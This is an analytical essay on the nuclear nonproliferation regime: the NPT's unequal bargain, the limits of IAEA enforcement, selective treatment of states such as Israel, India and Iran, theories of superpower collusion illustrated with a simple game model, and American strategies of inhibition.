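# Hierarchy and selective enforcement in the great-power management of nuclear nonproliferation

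## The nuclear treaty order and its exceptions

The nuclear nonproliferation regime is the collection of treaties, inspections, export rules and diplomatic pressure that limits the spread of nuclear weapons. Great powers designed most of it, and it binds states unequally. Its central agreement, the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), leaves five countries with their arsenals, while every other member promises never to acquire one. More than thirty states have explored acquiring nuclear weapons. Nine have them today, including the five recognised powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) and four others (India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea). AFP's *'Looming' risk of nuclear arms race, UN proliferation meeting hears* (2026) cites figures from the Stockholm research institute SIPRI showing that the nine held 12,241 warheads in January 2025.

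Governments have reacted very differently to nuclear weapons programs outside the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes as nuclear powers. Some of the states pursuing these programs faced sanctions or air strikes, while others kept their aid, trade and alliances. Scholars disagree about why, and about whether this unequal treatment has damaged the nonproliferation regime or helped it last.

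### The bargain of 1968

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain opened the NPT for signature on 1 July 1968, and it came into force in March 1970. The text, which the United Nations' disarmament office (UNODA) publishes as *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, has eleven articles and centres on an exchange. States without nuclear weapons promise not to make or acquire them (Article II) and to accept inspections (Article III). In return, they keep an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and members able to help them develop it promise to do so (Article IV). The nuclear powers promise not to hand their weapons to anyone or help other states build them (Article I). All parties promise to negotiate "in good faith" towards ending the arms race and disarmament (Article VI).

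States without nuclear weapons give up the option of acquiring them, and inspectors check that they comply. The disarmament promise is less exact because it has no deadline and inspectors don't check whether it is kept.

The treaty separates its two classes of member by date. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. China, the last of the five states to qualify, tested its first bomb in 1964. India first tested in 1974, so it can never meet this definition, whatever its size or conduct. Changing the date would require an amendment, which needs the votes of a majority of the parties, including all five nuclear powers, so any of the five can block it.

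The treaty originally had a term of twenty-five years. In May 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely, so the states without nuclear weapons could no longer use the threat of letting it lapse as leverage.

Almost every state belongs to the NPT. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) at a Glance* lists only India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan as outside it. South Sudan has existed only since 2011 and has no nuclear programme, so the other three are the important holdouts. They can join only as non-nuclear-weapon states, which would require them to disarm first, as South Africa did around 1990.

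North Korea's status under the treaty is less clear. It threatened to withdraw in 1993, announced that it had done so in 2003 and has since tested six nuclear devices, according to CP24's *North Korea says not bound by nuclear non-proliferation treaty* (2026). The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) still counts it among the treaty's 191 parties and describes the withdrawal as legally contested. In May 2026, North Korea's envoy to the United Nations declared that the treaty does not bind his country.

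Leaving the treaty is lawful in itself, so the dispute over North Korea concerns how it left. Under Article X, a party may withdraw on three months' notice if the party itself decides that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. Iran, which Israel and the United States attacked on 28 February 2026, is considering withdrawal. Its top security official said in September that the decision would depend on US behaviour, according to Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026). Members of parliament were still debating it in mid-November, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026).

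### What the inspectors can and cannot do

The inspectors work for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna. Governments founded it in the 1950s, before the NPT, to promote peaceful nuclear energy and to make sure that nobody turned its help to military use. The treaty then gave it a much larger job. In checks called safeguards, the Agency audits a country's nuclear material and sends inspectors to confirm that none of it has gone into weapons.

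How much the IAEA may inspect depends on a state's status under the NPT. Non-nuclear-weapon states in the treaty must accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. The five recognised nuclear powers have no such obligation, but they have signed "voluntary offer" agreements, which the Arms Control Association describes as covering civilian material at selected sites. In three states outside the treaty, the IAEA inspects only the items each has agreed to submit.

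After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq, a treaty member under full safeguards, had run a large secret weapons programme, some of it beside buildings they had been visiting. This led to the Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplement that gives the IAEA wider access to sites and information to look for activities a state never declared. By early 2026, according to the James Martin Center, 144 states had an Additional Protocol in force, while three treaty members (Equatorial Guinea, Guinea and Somalia) still lacked even the basic safeguards agreement.

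Under the standard safeguards agreement, the Agency can report a state without proving that it diverted material to weapons. It need only be "not able to verify that there has been no diversion." Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, argued that this wording avoids a standard of proof that inspectors could never meet, and that the evidence need only make diversion more likely than not. He also noted that the Agency's members have never agreed on a definition of "non-compliance", although finding it is the most serious step the Agency can take. Carlson took the term to mean a material breach, one that goes to the purpose of the agreement. By his count, the Agency had made such findings about six states: Iraq (1991), Romania (1992), North Korea (1993), Libya (2004), Iran (2006) and Syria (2011).

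Under the Statute of the IAEA, inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, which decides whether a state has failed to comply. The Board consists of 35 member governments. Some are elected, but the outgoing Board chooses others for being the most advanced in nuclear technology, which is a little at odds with the "sovereign equality" on which the Statute bases the Agency. Findlay (2015), in *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting*, found political controversy in the handling of every case. He thought it inevitable because governments with "divergent interests and allegiances" make the final judgement.

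Once the Board has found a breach, its powers are limited. It calls on the state to remedy the breach and reports the matter to the United Nations Security Council and General Assembly. It can cut off the Agency's own technical assistance and ask for the return of supplied materials. If the violations persist, the Agency's members can suspend the state's membership rights by a two-thirds vote. A government that built its programme at home or bought it on the black market loses very little from these measures. The Agency cannot fine a state, order an embargo or force its way into a building, and the NPT contains no court and no schedule of penalties.

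Punishment falls to whoever is willing to carry it out. The Security Council can authorise force or order sanctions that bind all UN members, but each of its five permanent members holds a veto, and these are the same five states whose weapons the NPT recognises. Individual governments can also impose their own sanctions, withhold aid or reactor fuel, threaten to end an alliance, or bomb the violator, but none has a duty to act against every violation. Selective enforcement, in which some violators are punished and others who did the same are not, can arise without a conspiracy because each government decides case by case whether enforcing the common rule is worthwhile.

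In Iran's case, two states used force long before the formal procedure reached the Security Council, which has the legal power to authorise it. The Agency had spent years asking about uranium traces at undeclared sites. On 12 June 2025 its Board found Iran in non-compliance, in a resolution summarised in the UK government's *NPT safeguards agreement with Iran* (2025). Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon followed. The Board did not report the breach to the Security Council until September 2026, almost fifteen months later. Murphy (2026), in *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, gave the vote as 23 to 3 with eight abstentions, and thought action by the Council unlikely because Russia and China, which voted against along with Niger, have vetoes. Iran has kept inspectors out of the bombed sites. Before the attacks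 it held an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent, enough for ten weapons if enriched further, and nobody outside Iran can say how much of it survives.

### Three kinds of unequal treatment

People who complain of a nuclear double standard may mean any of three things, which have different causes and need not be equally harmful.

One kind of inequality is written into the treaty itself. France may lawfully build new warheads for its submarines, while Germany would break the treaty by building even one. Nearly every government signed the treaty, so this inequality is the most sweeping kind, but it is also the most open, since they could all read the terms before signing.

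Exemption is a decision, open or tacit, not to apply a rule to a particular state. India's 1974 nuclear test used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, and India tested again in 1998. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which exporting countries formed in response to the 1974 test, bans nuclear sales to states that do not accept safeguards on all their facilities. In 2008 it waived this ban for India but kept it for other states in the same position, including Pakistan.

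States are also punished unevenly for the same offence, and the usual comparison is between Israel and Iraq. The Security Council has never sanctioned Israel for building nuclear weapons. Iraq never completed a bomb, yet Israel destroyed its safeguarded reactor in 1981, the Council made it disarm under sanctions after 1991, and the United States invaded in 2003, partly justifying the invasion by a nuclear programme that turned out no longer to exist.

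The comparison is politically powerful, but it has weaknesses as evidence. Iraq had joined the NPT and broke it, whereas Israel never joined. Iraq had also invaded Kuwait, which was the original reason for the sanctions. The two committed "the same offence" if the rule is that no further state should build the bomb, but only Iraq is guilty if the rule is that states should keep the treaties they sign.

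Cases inside the treaty offer a closer comparison. Findlay's study covers South Korea and Egypt as well as the six states on Carlson's list, because in 2004 and 2005 the Agency was investigating nuclear work that both had failed to declare. The Board reported neither to the Security Council. Both were partners of the United States, which looks like favouritism, but both cases also involved small-scale experiments, which would be an innocent reason for leniency. Most of the evidence on selective enforcement is similarly open to more than one explanation.

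A country can fall into more than one category. Israel also has something close to a tacit exemption, since American governments stopped pressing it to disarm decades ago. Pakistan had a temporary one in the 1980s, when the United States needed its help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan.

### Hierarchy and hegemony

Scholars of international relations usually start from anarchy, by which they mean only that no government stands above states. In a hierarchy, by contrast, some states hold rights or authority over others that the others do not hold in return. The NPT is legally hierarchical in this sense, although its members joined by consent.

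Some scholars use "hierarchy" for almost any lasting inequality of power. The American political scientist David Lake uses it more narrowly. In *Hierarchy in International Relations* (2009), he described authority between states as an exchange in which a dominant state provides order, above all protection from attack, and a subordinate state accepts that the dominant one may rightfully direct some of its choices. This authority comes in degrees, which Lake judged in security matters by signs such as the dominant state's troops on the subordinate's soil and the subordinate's lack of other alliances.

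Japan, Germany and South Korea are fairly close to the model of hierarchy in which a state accepts American direction in return for protection. The United States has promised to defend all three and stations forces in them, and none has nuclear weapons of its own. The model does not apply to Iran, which receives no American protection, recognises no American right to direct it and therefore faces coercion. The nonproliferation regime contains both kinds of relationship, and the difference matters for enforcement. A protector can discipline an ally by threatening to withdraw its protection, but carrying out the threat would give the ally a stronger reason to build a bomb.

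A hegemon is a state strong enough to set rules for most others and to uphold them. In nuclear matters the word usually refers to the United States, though the Soviet Union did much to set and uphold the rules during the Cold War. Theories of hegemony began in the study of the world economy. The economist Charles Kindleberger blamed the depth of the 1930s depression on the lack of any country both able and willing to stabilise the system. Later writers argued more generally that common rules survive when one very strong state finds it worthwhile to bear most of the burden of maintaining them.

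Exceptions arise because a hegemon usually loses more by punishing a friend than by punishing an enemy. It has little trade or cooperation with an enemy to lose, but a friend can respond by closing a military base, ending intelligence sharing or turning to a rival for protection. A hegemon obliged to treat Israel, India and Pakistan as it treated Iraq might have stopped enforcing the nonproliferation rule against anyone. In that case, keeping the rule at all could require a few exceptions.

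More than 180 states have renounced nuclear weapons, and they can see which states were granted exceptions. Hanson (2026) called the treaty remarkably successful but highly fragile, at risk of fraying because of its built-in inequalities and the resentment they cause. According to the United Nations' *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons NPT 2026*, the treaty's five-yearly review conference ended in May 2026 without consensus; the previous two had also failed to agree on substance. These failures are weak evidence that exceptions are damaging the treaty, since the war in Ukraine strongly affected the 2022 conference and almost no member has left. It is still unclear whether exceptions for friends make the order easier to maintain or gradually weaken it.

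## Collusion between the superpowers

In the 1960s, despite their rivalry, the United States and the Soviet Union wrote most of the Non-Proliferation Treaty together and then pressed other governments to join it. Each did so against the wishes of some of its own allies. This is surprising because one would expect each to arm its friends and obstruct only its enemies.

In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman used a game-theoretic model to argue that widespread nonproliferation was possible only because the superpowers colluded. Such a model represents mathematically how each player's best choice depends on what the others do. By colluding, the superpowers cooperated despite their rivalry to hold third states, including their own allies, to a rule. The historian Elisabeth Roehrlich discussed the choice of word in Maddux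 and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017). Coe and Vaynman preferred "collusion" to "cooperation" because the superpowers reached their understanding privately, sometimes disguised it, and put the burden on certain other states.

### The bargain and the cartel

The NPT's deeper attraction is mutual restraint, though diplomats usually describe its exchange of promises as a grand bargain. Most governments would rather go without the bomb, if their neighbours do too, than live in a region where everyone has one. On this view, nobody could force the nuclear powers to disarm or the others to renounce the bomb, so only rules that both sides accepted could work (Carnegie Endowment 2010).

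A voluntary bargain cannot stop a government that wants the bomb whatever its neighbours do. Coe and Vaynman called such states spoilers. The damage a spoiler does goes beyond its own arsenal, because its neighbours had agreed to forgo the bomb on the understanding that everyone nearby would too.

The rewards in the bargain were also weaker than they look. Vaynman makes this argument in *The Origins of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Gavin, Gheorghe and colleagues, 2015), drawing on research by the political scientist Dane Swango. Help with nuclear energy appealed mainly to countries that had no nuclear technology, which were not the ones that worried the American government. The United States had also been giving such help before the treaty existed and could go on giving it to states that never signed, so a government that stayed out would not necessarily lose anything.

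The rival account treats the NPT as a cartel in which the states that already had the bomb agreed to keep everyone else from getting it, and used bribes and threats to do so. The account explains why the treaty defined its membership classes by date, and why so much pressure accompanied the signatures.

But coercion can harm the state that uses it. Threatening an ally strains the alliance, sanctions reduce the sender's own trade, and bombing a reactor may start a war. Most of the treaty's members could never have built a bomb, so the superpowers did not need to coerce them, but the few dozen that might have built one would have been too many to police if all of them had resisted. The cartel account also depends on the offer of nuclear energy working as a bribe, but Vaynman pointed out that a bribe gives governments little reason to join if they can collect it without joining.

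### How the two accounts fit together

Coe and Vaynman argued that each account explains what the other leaves out. In their view, most states prefer a world with few nuclear powers to one with many, so they will abstain if they expect others to. A few will not abstain on any terms, and if nobody stops them, the rest will no longer have a reason to abstain. The superpowers can stop these states as long as there are only a few, but they will make the effort only if they act together.

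The first three steps support one another. The superpowers' coercion of the spoilers makes it safe for other governments to do without the bomb. Most of them do, which leaves the superpowers with few states to coerce. The historian Hal Brands, in Maddux and Macdonald's forum, thought the first effect especially important. A government is more willing to hold back if it believes that the great powers will hold its competitors back too.

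Actual coercion may therefore be rare even in a regime that depends on it. Coe and Vaynman concluded that the regime had substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons, whereas earlier studies had found that it did not. One possible reason is that the superpowers also pressured states outside the treaty. Where they did, comparing members with non-members would understate the effect of the regime as a whole.

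The same mutual support makes the arrangement fragile. If several more states became spoilers at once, enforcement would become harder just as other governments were losing confidence in it. The argument doesn't establish how many spoilers the superpowers could police. The number presumably depends on which states they are, since coercing Libya was much easier for the United States than coercing West Germany would have been.

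### Why neither superpower would act alone

Restraining an ally strains the alliance, and it is dangerous if the other side does not restrain its own allies. If the American government had forced West Germany to renounce the bomb while the Soviet Union armed its allies, it would have faced a stronger opposing bloc and had a resentful partner. Soviet leaders likewise worried about restraining their allies while the United States armed its own.

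A small calculation, far cruder than Coe and Vaynman's model, shows the difficulty. Suppose that each superpower has one ally that wants the bomb, and let:

- *v* be the value to a superpower of having its own ally armed (a stronger partner, minus whatever trouble that partner then causes);
- *c* be the cost of holding that ally back;
- *h* be the harm a superpower suffers if the rival's ally gets the bomb.

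Each superpower ends up with −*c* if both restrain their allies and *v* − *h* if neither does. Both are therefore better off with mutual restraint whenever *v* + *c* is less than *h*. But a superpower that lets its ally arm while its rival restrains its own gets *v*, which is better than −*c* as long as *v* + *c* is more than zero.

With *v* = 0, *c* = 2 and *h* = 4, the outcomes are as follows, with the American result first in each pair.

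| | Soviet Union restrains its ally | Soviet Union lets its ally arm |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains its ally** | −2, −2 | −6, 0 |
| **United States lets its ally arm** | 0, −6 | −4, −4 |

The superpowers face a prisoner's dilemma. The United States is better off by 2 if it lets its ally arm, whatever the Soviet Union does, and the Soviet Union has the same incentive. If they play once, both allies get the bomb and each superpower ends up with −4, although both would have preferred the −2 they would get by restraining their allies.

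Repeating the game can deter cheating. A superpower that cheats gains 2 once, but if the other retaliates by arming its own ally, it gets 2 less in every later round than it would under mutual restraint. The deal can therefore hold if both sides expect to keep dealing with each other and can see whether the other is cheating. Inspectors and spy satellites helped them detect cheating.

States that belonged to neither camp posed another problem. Both superpowers might want a neutral country to stay non-nuclear, but each would rather the other took on the burden of pressuring it. A state under pressure from one superpower could also go to the other for reactors or protection. Leopoldo Nuti, a historian otherwise critical of Coe and Vaynman's article, found plenty of evidence in it that neither superpower took advantage of this by trying to offer help or reassurance to governments seeking the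 bomb.

### The decade of sharing

The superpowers began colluding surprisingly late, given how useful collusion seemed. In the 1950s they were competing to spread nuclear technology. In *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing*, Colgan and Miller (2019) explained this competition through hierarchy. Each superpower led a group of subordinate states and could affect the other's group without giving orders there.

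They identified three ways this happened. The first was competitive shaming, in which one superpower damages the other's standing with its followers and with undecided states. They argued that Soviet shaming pushed the United States into Atoms for Peace, the programme of civilian nuclear assistance that President Eisenhower announced in December 1953. The American government hoped the programme would strengthen its clients' loyalty and attract new clients. The second was outbidding, which the Soviet Union tried with a sharing programme of its own. The third was cooperation. The technology the two superpowers were handing out could one day make their followers independent of them, so they jointly created the IAEA to contain that risk.

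American officials were fairly candid about this purpose in private. Roehrlich quoted Harold Stassen, Eisenhower's disarmament adviser, who said in early 1956 that the priority was to "prevent, retard, or minimize" weapons programmes in other countries. The concept of proliferation had hardly formed by then. Roehrlich found only one use of the word, in a warning about the proliferation of paper, in the hundreds of pages of records from that year's conference on the Agency's statute.

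Safeguards on civilian exports did not stop the superpowers from deliberately helping allies acquire nuclear weapons, and both did so to some extent. The Soviet Union gave China substantial help with building a bomb in the late 1950s, then withdrew that help. The United States helped Britain and stationed nuclear weapons with other NATO allies. Nuti recounted that a US congressional committee inspected American bases in Europe in 1960 and found that control over the weapons had become dangerously weak. Coe and Vaynman thought that the superpowers could have promoted a nonproliferation treaty as early as the 1950s, but that each still saw advantages in letting selected clients have the bomb.

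In the calculation above, this amounts to a high *v*. If an armed ally is worth 3 to its patron instead of 0, each superpower gets −1 when both allies arm, which is better than the −2 it gets from mutual restraint. The superpowers therefore have no reason to collude until *v* falls or *h* rises.

The record of the 1950s counts against the simplest form of the cartel account, because a far-sighted cartel would have shut out new nuclear states when its lead was greatest. Nicholas Miller, Colgan's co-author, made this point in Gavin and colleagues' forum, where he described great powers that were "learning on the job" and made their important advances only after a shock. The early record is also a problem for Coe and Vaynman, who date the start of collusion to the mid-1960s. Roehrlich asked how the creation of the IAEA and the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 fit that account. A possible reply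 is that these earlier agreements required little sacrifice, since neither obliged a superpower to deny nuclear weapons to an ally it wanted to arm, whereas the NPT did.

### Writing the treaty

Coe and Vaynman attribute the superpowers' change of mind to experience with their allies. France tested a bomb in 1960, and in 1966 its president, Charles de Gaulle, pulled its forces out of NATO's military command. China tested one in 1964, when it was already openly denouncing its former Soviet patron. In Coe and Vaynman's account, having to deal with these "newly obstreperous" allies made both superpowers more willing to bear the burdens of enforcement.

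The negotiators still had to agree on what counted as transferring nuclear weapons. The United States was promoting a Multilateral Force, a NATO fleet carrying nuclear missiles with crews from several countries, partly to satisfy West Germany without letting it build its own weapons. Soviet officials saw this as a way of bringing West Germany closer to control of nuclear weapons. *Negotiations on Articles I II of the NPT* (2025), from the PIR Center, a Russian research institute, traces how the wording changed. American law had prohibited transferring nuclear weapons "to another country", while the NPT prohibits transferring them "to any recipient whatsoever", which includes an alliance.

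In the compromise, the United States gave up the fleet, and the Soviet Union accepted a text that let American weapons remain on allied territory as long as the United States kept control of them. The wording left an ambiguity that Russian governments have since exploited, and criticism of NATO's nuclear sharing is now a fixed part of Russia's position on European security.

In August 1967 the two governments presented identical drafts to the disarmament conference in Geneva, leaving the article on inspections blank because they had not yet agreed on it. Personal trust seems to have helped. William Potter and Sarah Bidgood write in *The Good Old Days of the Cold War*, published in War on the Rocks, that the Soviet negotiator Roland Timerbaev and his American counterpart George Bunn settled the scope of IAEA inspections on a hike by Lake Geneva. States without nuclear weapons then pushed for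 larger rewards, and some of what they got was vague. Vaynman interprets the evidence as showing that few people expected the superpowers to fully honour the promise of technical help.

The superpowers also kept for themselves a technology they forbade to others. Both were enthusiastic about "peaceful nuclear explosions" for jobs such as digging canals. By Potter and Bidgood's count, the United States carried out 27 of them and the Soviet Union 122. Such a device differs from a bomb only in its stated purpose, so the NPT bars other members from making one. India, which had not joined the treaty, called its 1974 test a peaceful nuclear explosion.

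### Evidence from enforcement

Enforcing a treaty together is stronger evidence of collusion than writing it together, because signing is easy. Coe and Vaynman's theory predicts that both superpowers will oppose a state that refuses to join the NPT or comply with it, or at least that neither will protect that state from the other. To test this, they compiled a data set of how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply, and the reactions supported the theory's predictions.

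Data of this kind can miss cases in which a patron quietly talks an ally out of a weapons programme, because there may be no violation to record. They also do not show whether superpowers that failed to react to a violation had agreed to tolerate it or simply did not care. Individual cases are useful because the documents sometimes show what officials were thinking.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group is one such case. After India's 1974 test, Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, wanted exporting countries to tighten their rules but worried that the United States would look like "everyone's maiden aunt". His staff suggested bringing in the Soviet Union first. Potter and Bidgood quote another senior official, Robert Ingersoll, as saying that Soviet policy was no looser than American policy on any kind of nuclear export. The resistance came from within the Western alliance. France held out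 for some time, and West Germany was selling sensitive technology. According to William Burr's research, which Vaynman cited in Gavin and colleagues' forum, Kissinger complained that the West European allies had been more troublesome than the Soviet Union.

In 1977, Soviet intelligence discovered, probably through a spy in the South African navy, that South Africa was preparing a nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert. The Soviet government passed the information to the United States and asked it to intervene. American intelligence confirmed the finding, and the United States and other Western governments pressed South Africa until it stopped the preparations. NTI, an American nonprofit that works on nuclear threats, pointed out that the superpowers were backing opposite sides in the Horn of Africa at the time.

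The Soviet Union risked exposing its spy, and the United States damaged its relations with a friendly anti-communist government. But this was an easy case for Soviet leaders, who had no friendship with South Africa to lose. The superpowers prevented a test but did not end the programme, and South Africa went on to build six bombs in secret.

Potter and Bidgood report that states without nuclear weapons complained of "superpower collusion" at the time, decades before political scientists took up the phrase.

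### Parity and the German question

Nuti accepted that the superpowers had colluded but doubted Coe and Vaynman's explanation of why they started. He gave more weight to strategic parity and West Germany.

The Soviet Union was approaching strategic parity, the ability to strike the United States about as hard as the United States could strike it. While American cities were out of reach, sharing weapons with allies strengthened NATO at little risk to Americans. Once those cities were vulnerable, an ally with its own bomb might drag the United States into a war that would destroy them. The Berlin crisis and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 made this danger clear, and both governments began trying to stabilise Europe. On this account, restraint on nuclear weapons resulted from that wider settlement rather than causing it.

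Nuti thought that China mattered less than Germany to the Soviets. He relied on research by the historian Balazs Szalontai, who had found that a Soviet diplomat at the United Nations described the treaty as "directed against" West Germany. The diplomat said that no serious international tension would follow even if India or Pakistan got the bomb, whereas West German nuclear weapons could bring on a third world war.

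This is strong evidence about Soviet motives. It fits the logic of collusion quite well but fits Coe and Vaynman's explanation poorly, since West Germany was an American ally. Coe and Vaynman attributed the change to a fall in *v*, the value of a nuclear-armed ally, whereas fear of West Germany corresponds to a very large *h*, the harm from the rival's ally getting the bomb. Parity also lowers *v*, because an armed ally becomes a danger to its own patron. Any of these changes could have made mutual restraint worthwhile, but they happened within a few years of one another, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

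If collusion had been mainly about West Germany, it should have faded once that country accepted the treaty, a process that began when West Germany signed in 1969. But the superpowers cooperated on the Nuclear Suppliers Group and on South Africa several years later. Nuti seems to explain better how collusion began, at least in Moscow, while Coe and Vaynman seem to explain better why it continued. These judgments are tentative because Soviet archives are harder to use than Western ones. Vaynman herself complained that the new histories of the regime contained little about the Soviet Union.

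Herzog (2019), in *After the Negotiations*, found good insights in the theory but objected that it does not show in detail how the superpowers varied their pressure and rewards from one state to another, and that it ignores the gap between signing a treaty and ratifying it. Japan took six years to ratify the NPT and Egypt more than twelve, and during that time each had endorsed the rule without being fully bound by it. Nuti objected to sorting states into nuclear and non-nuclear when many were in between. He also thought that a theory so detached from its period could not explain why both superpowers went after some nuclear programmes and treated others with "benign neglect".

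### What an exemption does to the deal

That neglect matters for the question of exceptions. Coe and Vaynman's theory concerns how rivals jointly enforce a rule. The following point about exempting friends is an inference from their argument, not one of their findings.

If each superpower restrains its allies on condition that the other does the same, a superpower that lets a friend have the bomb has broken the deal. It has avoided the burden of restraint and left its rival to suffer the harm. The rival's natural response is to claim an equivalent exemption for a friend of its own, since players in a repeated game deter cheating by answering in kind. An exemption would then not only add a nuclear state but also make the rival less willing to enforce the rule elsewhere.

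By the same logic, a rival has little reason to retaliate over a bomb that does not threaten it. Judging by the diplomat's remark, Soviet leaders would have treated an American exemption for West Germany as a grave breach, but one for a distant neutral country as a minor matter. A patron can also make an exemption easier to ignore by having the friendly state keep its weapons hidden. Exemptions should therefore go mostly to states whose bombs the other superpower can tolerate, which may be part of why Germany and Japan never received one.

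Soviet policy towards India comes closest to a test of collusion. In 1967 and 1968 Soviet officials were annoyed by Indian criticism of the NPT because it might encourage West Germany to resist the treaty. Yet the Soviet government refrained from criticising India's 1974 nuclear test. By then the United States had already stopped pressing Israel over its weapons, so the order of events is what one would expect if the Soviet Union exempted India to match the American exemption for Israel.

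The reasons Szalontai found do not support that reading, because neither concerns Israel. West Germany was by then committed to the treaty, and a nuclear India could help balance China. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, Soviet leaders were even willing to tolerate an Indian attack on the nuclear facilities of Pakistan, an American partner. Nuti saw a "remarkable symmetry" between the superpowers, each of which set nonproliferation aside when something more urgent came up, but such symmetry can arise without either side responding to the other. The inference about matching exemptions is logically sound, but the Cold War record gives it little direct support.

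The superpowers never wrote down which states their understanding on nonproliferation covered. If both had tacitly excluded some countries from the start, leniency towards those countries did not violate it. An observer who sees only the leniency therefore cannot tell whether a superpower was breaking the understanding or acting within it.

### When only one superpower is left

Coe and Vaynman built their theory for a world with two superpowers, and the political scientist Julia Macdonald asked how much of it still applies without them. When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, the United States lost a rival that might exploit its restraint, but also a partner that shared the burden of enforcing nonproliferation. Macdonald pointed to the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran as a sign that the United States was still enforcing the rule, though the burden was growing. She asked whether it would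 continue if it became less willing or less able, and whether a rising power such as China would want to collude as the Soviet Union had.

The first two decades after the Cold War were fairly encouraging for nonproliferation. As the Arms Control Association recounts, the United States and Russia worked together to persuade Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine to give up the Soviet weapons on their territory, and both later helped to negotiate the agreement with Iran. The People's Republic of China had publicly favoured the spread of nuclear weapons in its early years as a way to break the superpowers' dominance, but by the early 1990s it saw considerable value in preventing it. The great powers' interest in keeping the bomb from others evidently did not depend on there being only two of them.

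More recently that interest has had to compete with others, and Petrovics (2026), in *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, argued that competition among the United States, China and Russia is eroding the regime. Collusion is also harder among three powers than between two. When there were only two superpowers, each knew whom to blame if the other's friend acquired a bomb. Three powers have three relationships to manage instead of one, and each can hope that the other two will bear the burden of enforcement. If one power exempts a friend, that friend may threaten only one of the other two, which would then have to decide whether to retaliate alone.

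## American efforts to restrain friends and rivals alike

Collusion requires at least two great powers willing to act together, but two other theories explain the nonproliferation regime mainly by what the United States did, with or without Soviet help. The historian Francis Gavin argues that American governments have tried to keep almost every country, including friends, from getting nuclear weapons, because each new nuclear power limits what the United States can do. The political scientist Rebecca Davis Gibbons, in *The Hegemon's Tool Kit* (2022), asks how American officials got other governments to sign nonproliferation agreements. If either is right, the United States had strong reasons not to exempt its friends. Yet Israel, Pakistan and South Africa all built nuclear weapons while on fairly good terms with the United States.

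### A third aim of American strategy

Histories of American foreign policy since 1945 usually describe two large aims: containing the Soviet Union and opening other countries to trade and liberal politics. In *Strategies of Inhibition*, Gavin (2015) added a third, inhibition, by which he meant American efforts to slow, halt or reverse the spread of nuclear weapons and to limit the consequences where those efforts failed. He considered it a pillar of grand strategy (a state's overall view of its aims and how to achieve them) that was often independent of the other two and sometimes at odds with them.

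Gavin grouped the tools of inhibition as legal, coercive and assuring. The legal tools include treaties and norms against the bomb. The coercive tools include sanctions, threats to abandon an ally, and preventive attack. Assurance means promising to defend other countries, and backing that promise with arms sales and American troops, so that they feel safe without a bomb of their own. A defence treaty with Japan and an air raid on an Iranian enrichment plant can both serve this policy by limiting the number of governments with nuclear weapons, though few people would connect the two.

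American nonproliferation tools sometimes work against one another. Anderson, Bell and Tretter point out in *The End of Inhibition* (2023) that an alliance that reassures its members may frighten an adversary into wanting a bomb. Help with civilian reactors gives the United States leverage over another country's nuclear programme but also teaches that country skills useful for building weapons. The large arsenal that protects American allies makes it awkward for the United States to urge restraint on everyone else.

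Gavin argues that the United States made this effort out of self-interest, to protect itself from nuclear attack and preserve its freedom to act abroad. A country that can send its forces almost anywhere has the most to lose when other states become able to deter it, so the strongest power should oppose proliferation most. It has reason to worry about friends too, because a nuclear-armed friend might start a war that draws it in, or might not stay a friend. Iran was a close American partner until its 1979 revolution.

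Gavin denied that Iran's ideology or regional ambitions were the main reason the United States tried to stop its nuclear programme. By his logic, a friendly Iran would have faced pressure too. The best test of his theory is therefore how the United States has treated its actual friends.

In *Rethinking the Bomb* (2019), Gavin argued that the United States had neither settled for a small nuclear arsenal nor watched calmly as other states acquired theirs. It had almost no fear of invasion, yet it spent more on nuclear forces than anyone else and planned to use them early in a war. Theorists of the "nuclear revolution" had expected the opposite, because they held that a few well-protected weapons make any state safe from invasion. Kenneth Waltz, an influential member of this school, thought that nuclear weapons "make alliances obsolete".

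Gavin argues that the United States bought accurate missiles and learned to track Soviet submarines to reassure its allies. To keep West Germany from wanting a bomb, an American president had to convince it that he would risk nuclear war on its behalf, even over West Berlin, a city a hundred miles inside hostile territory. That promise was hard to believe if the Soviet Union could respond by destroying American cities. The new capabilities might have let the United States destroy part of the Soviet arsenal first. Gavin did not think American leaders seriously contemplated such a strike, but being able to attempt one made their promises more credible.

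During the Cold War, inhibition is difficult to separate from containment as an explanation for American alliances, because the same forces also deterred the Soviet Union. The two are easier to separate after 1991, when the alliances outlived the Soviet Union and in some cases expanded, which containment alone cannot explain. Inhibition can explain this, although alliances also give the United States bases and influence that it might want to keep for other reasons.

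The best direct evidence for Gavin's argument comes from allies that gave up their nuclear programmes. Anderson and colleagues credit American pressure or persuasion in West Germany, South Korea, Sweden and Taiwan, and they report that scholars increasingly agree that nonproliferation has been a core part of American strategy. Soon after the Second World War, the United States cut off nuclear cooperation with Britain, its partner in building the first bombs. In the 1970s it threatened to withdraw military support from South Korea, even though South Korea had fought beside American troops in Vietnam. Sukin (2023), in a review of *The Hegemon's Tool Kit*, thought these threats were probably instrumental in bringing South Korea into the NPT.

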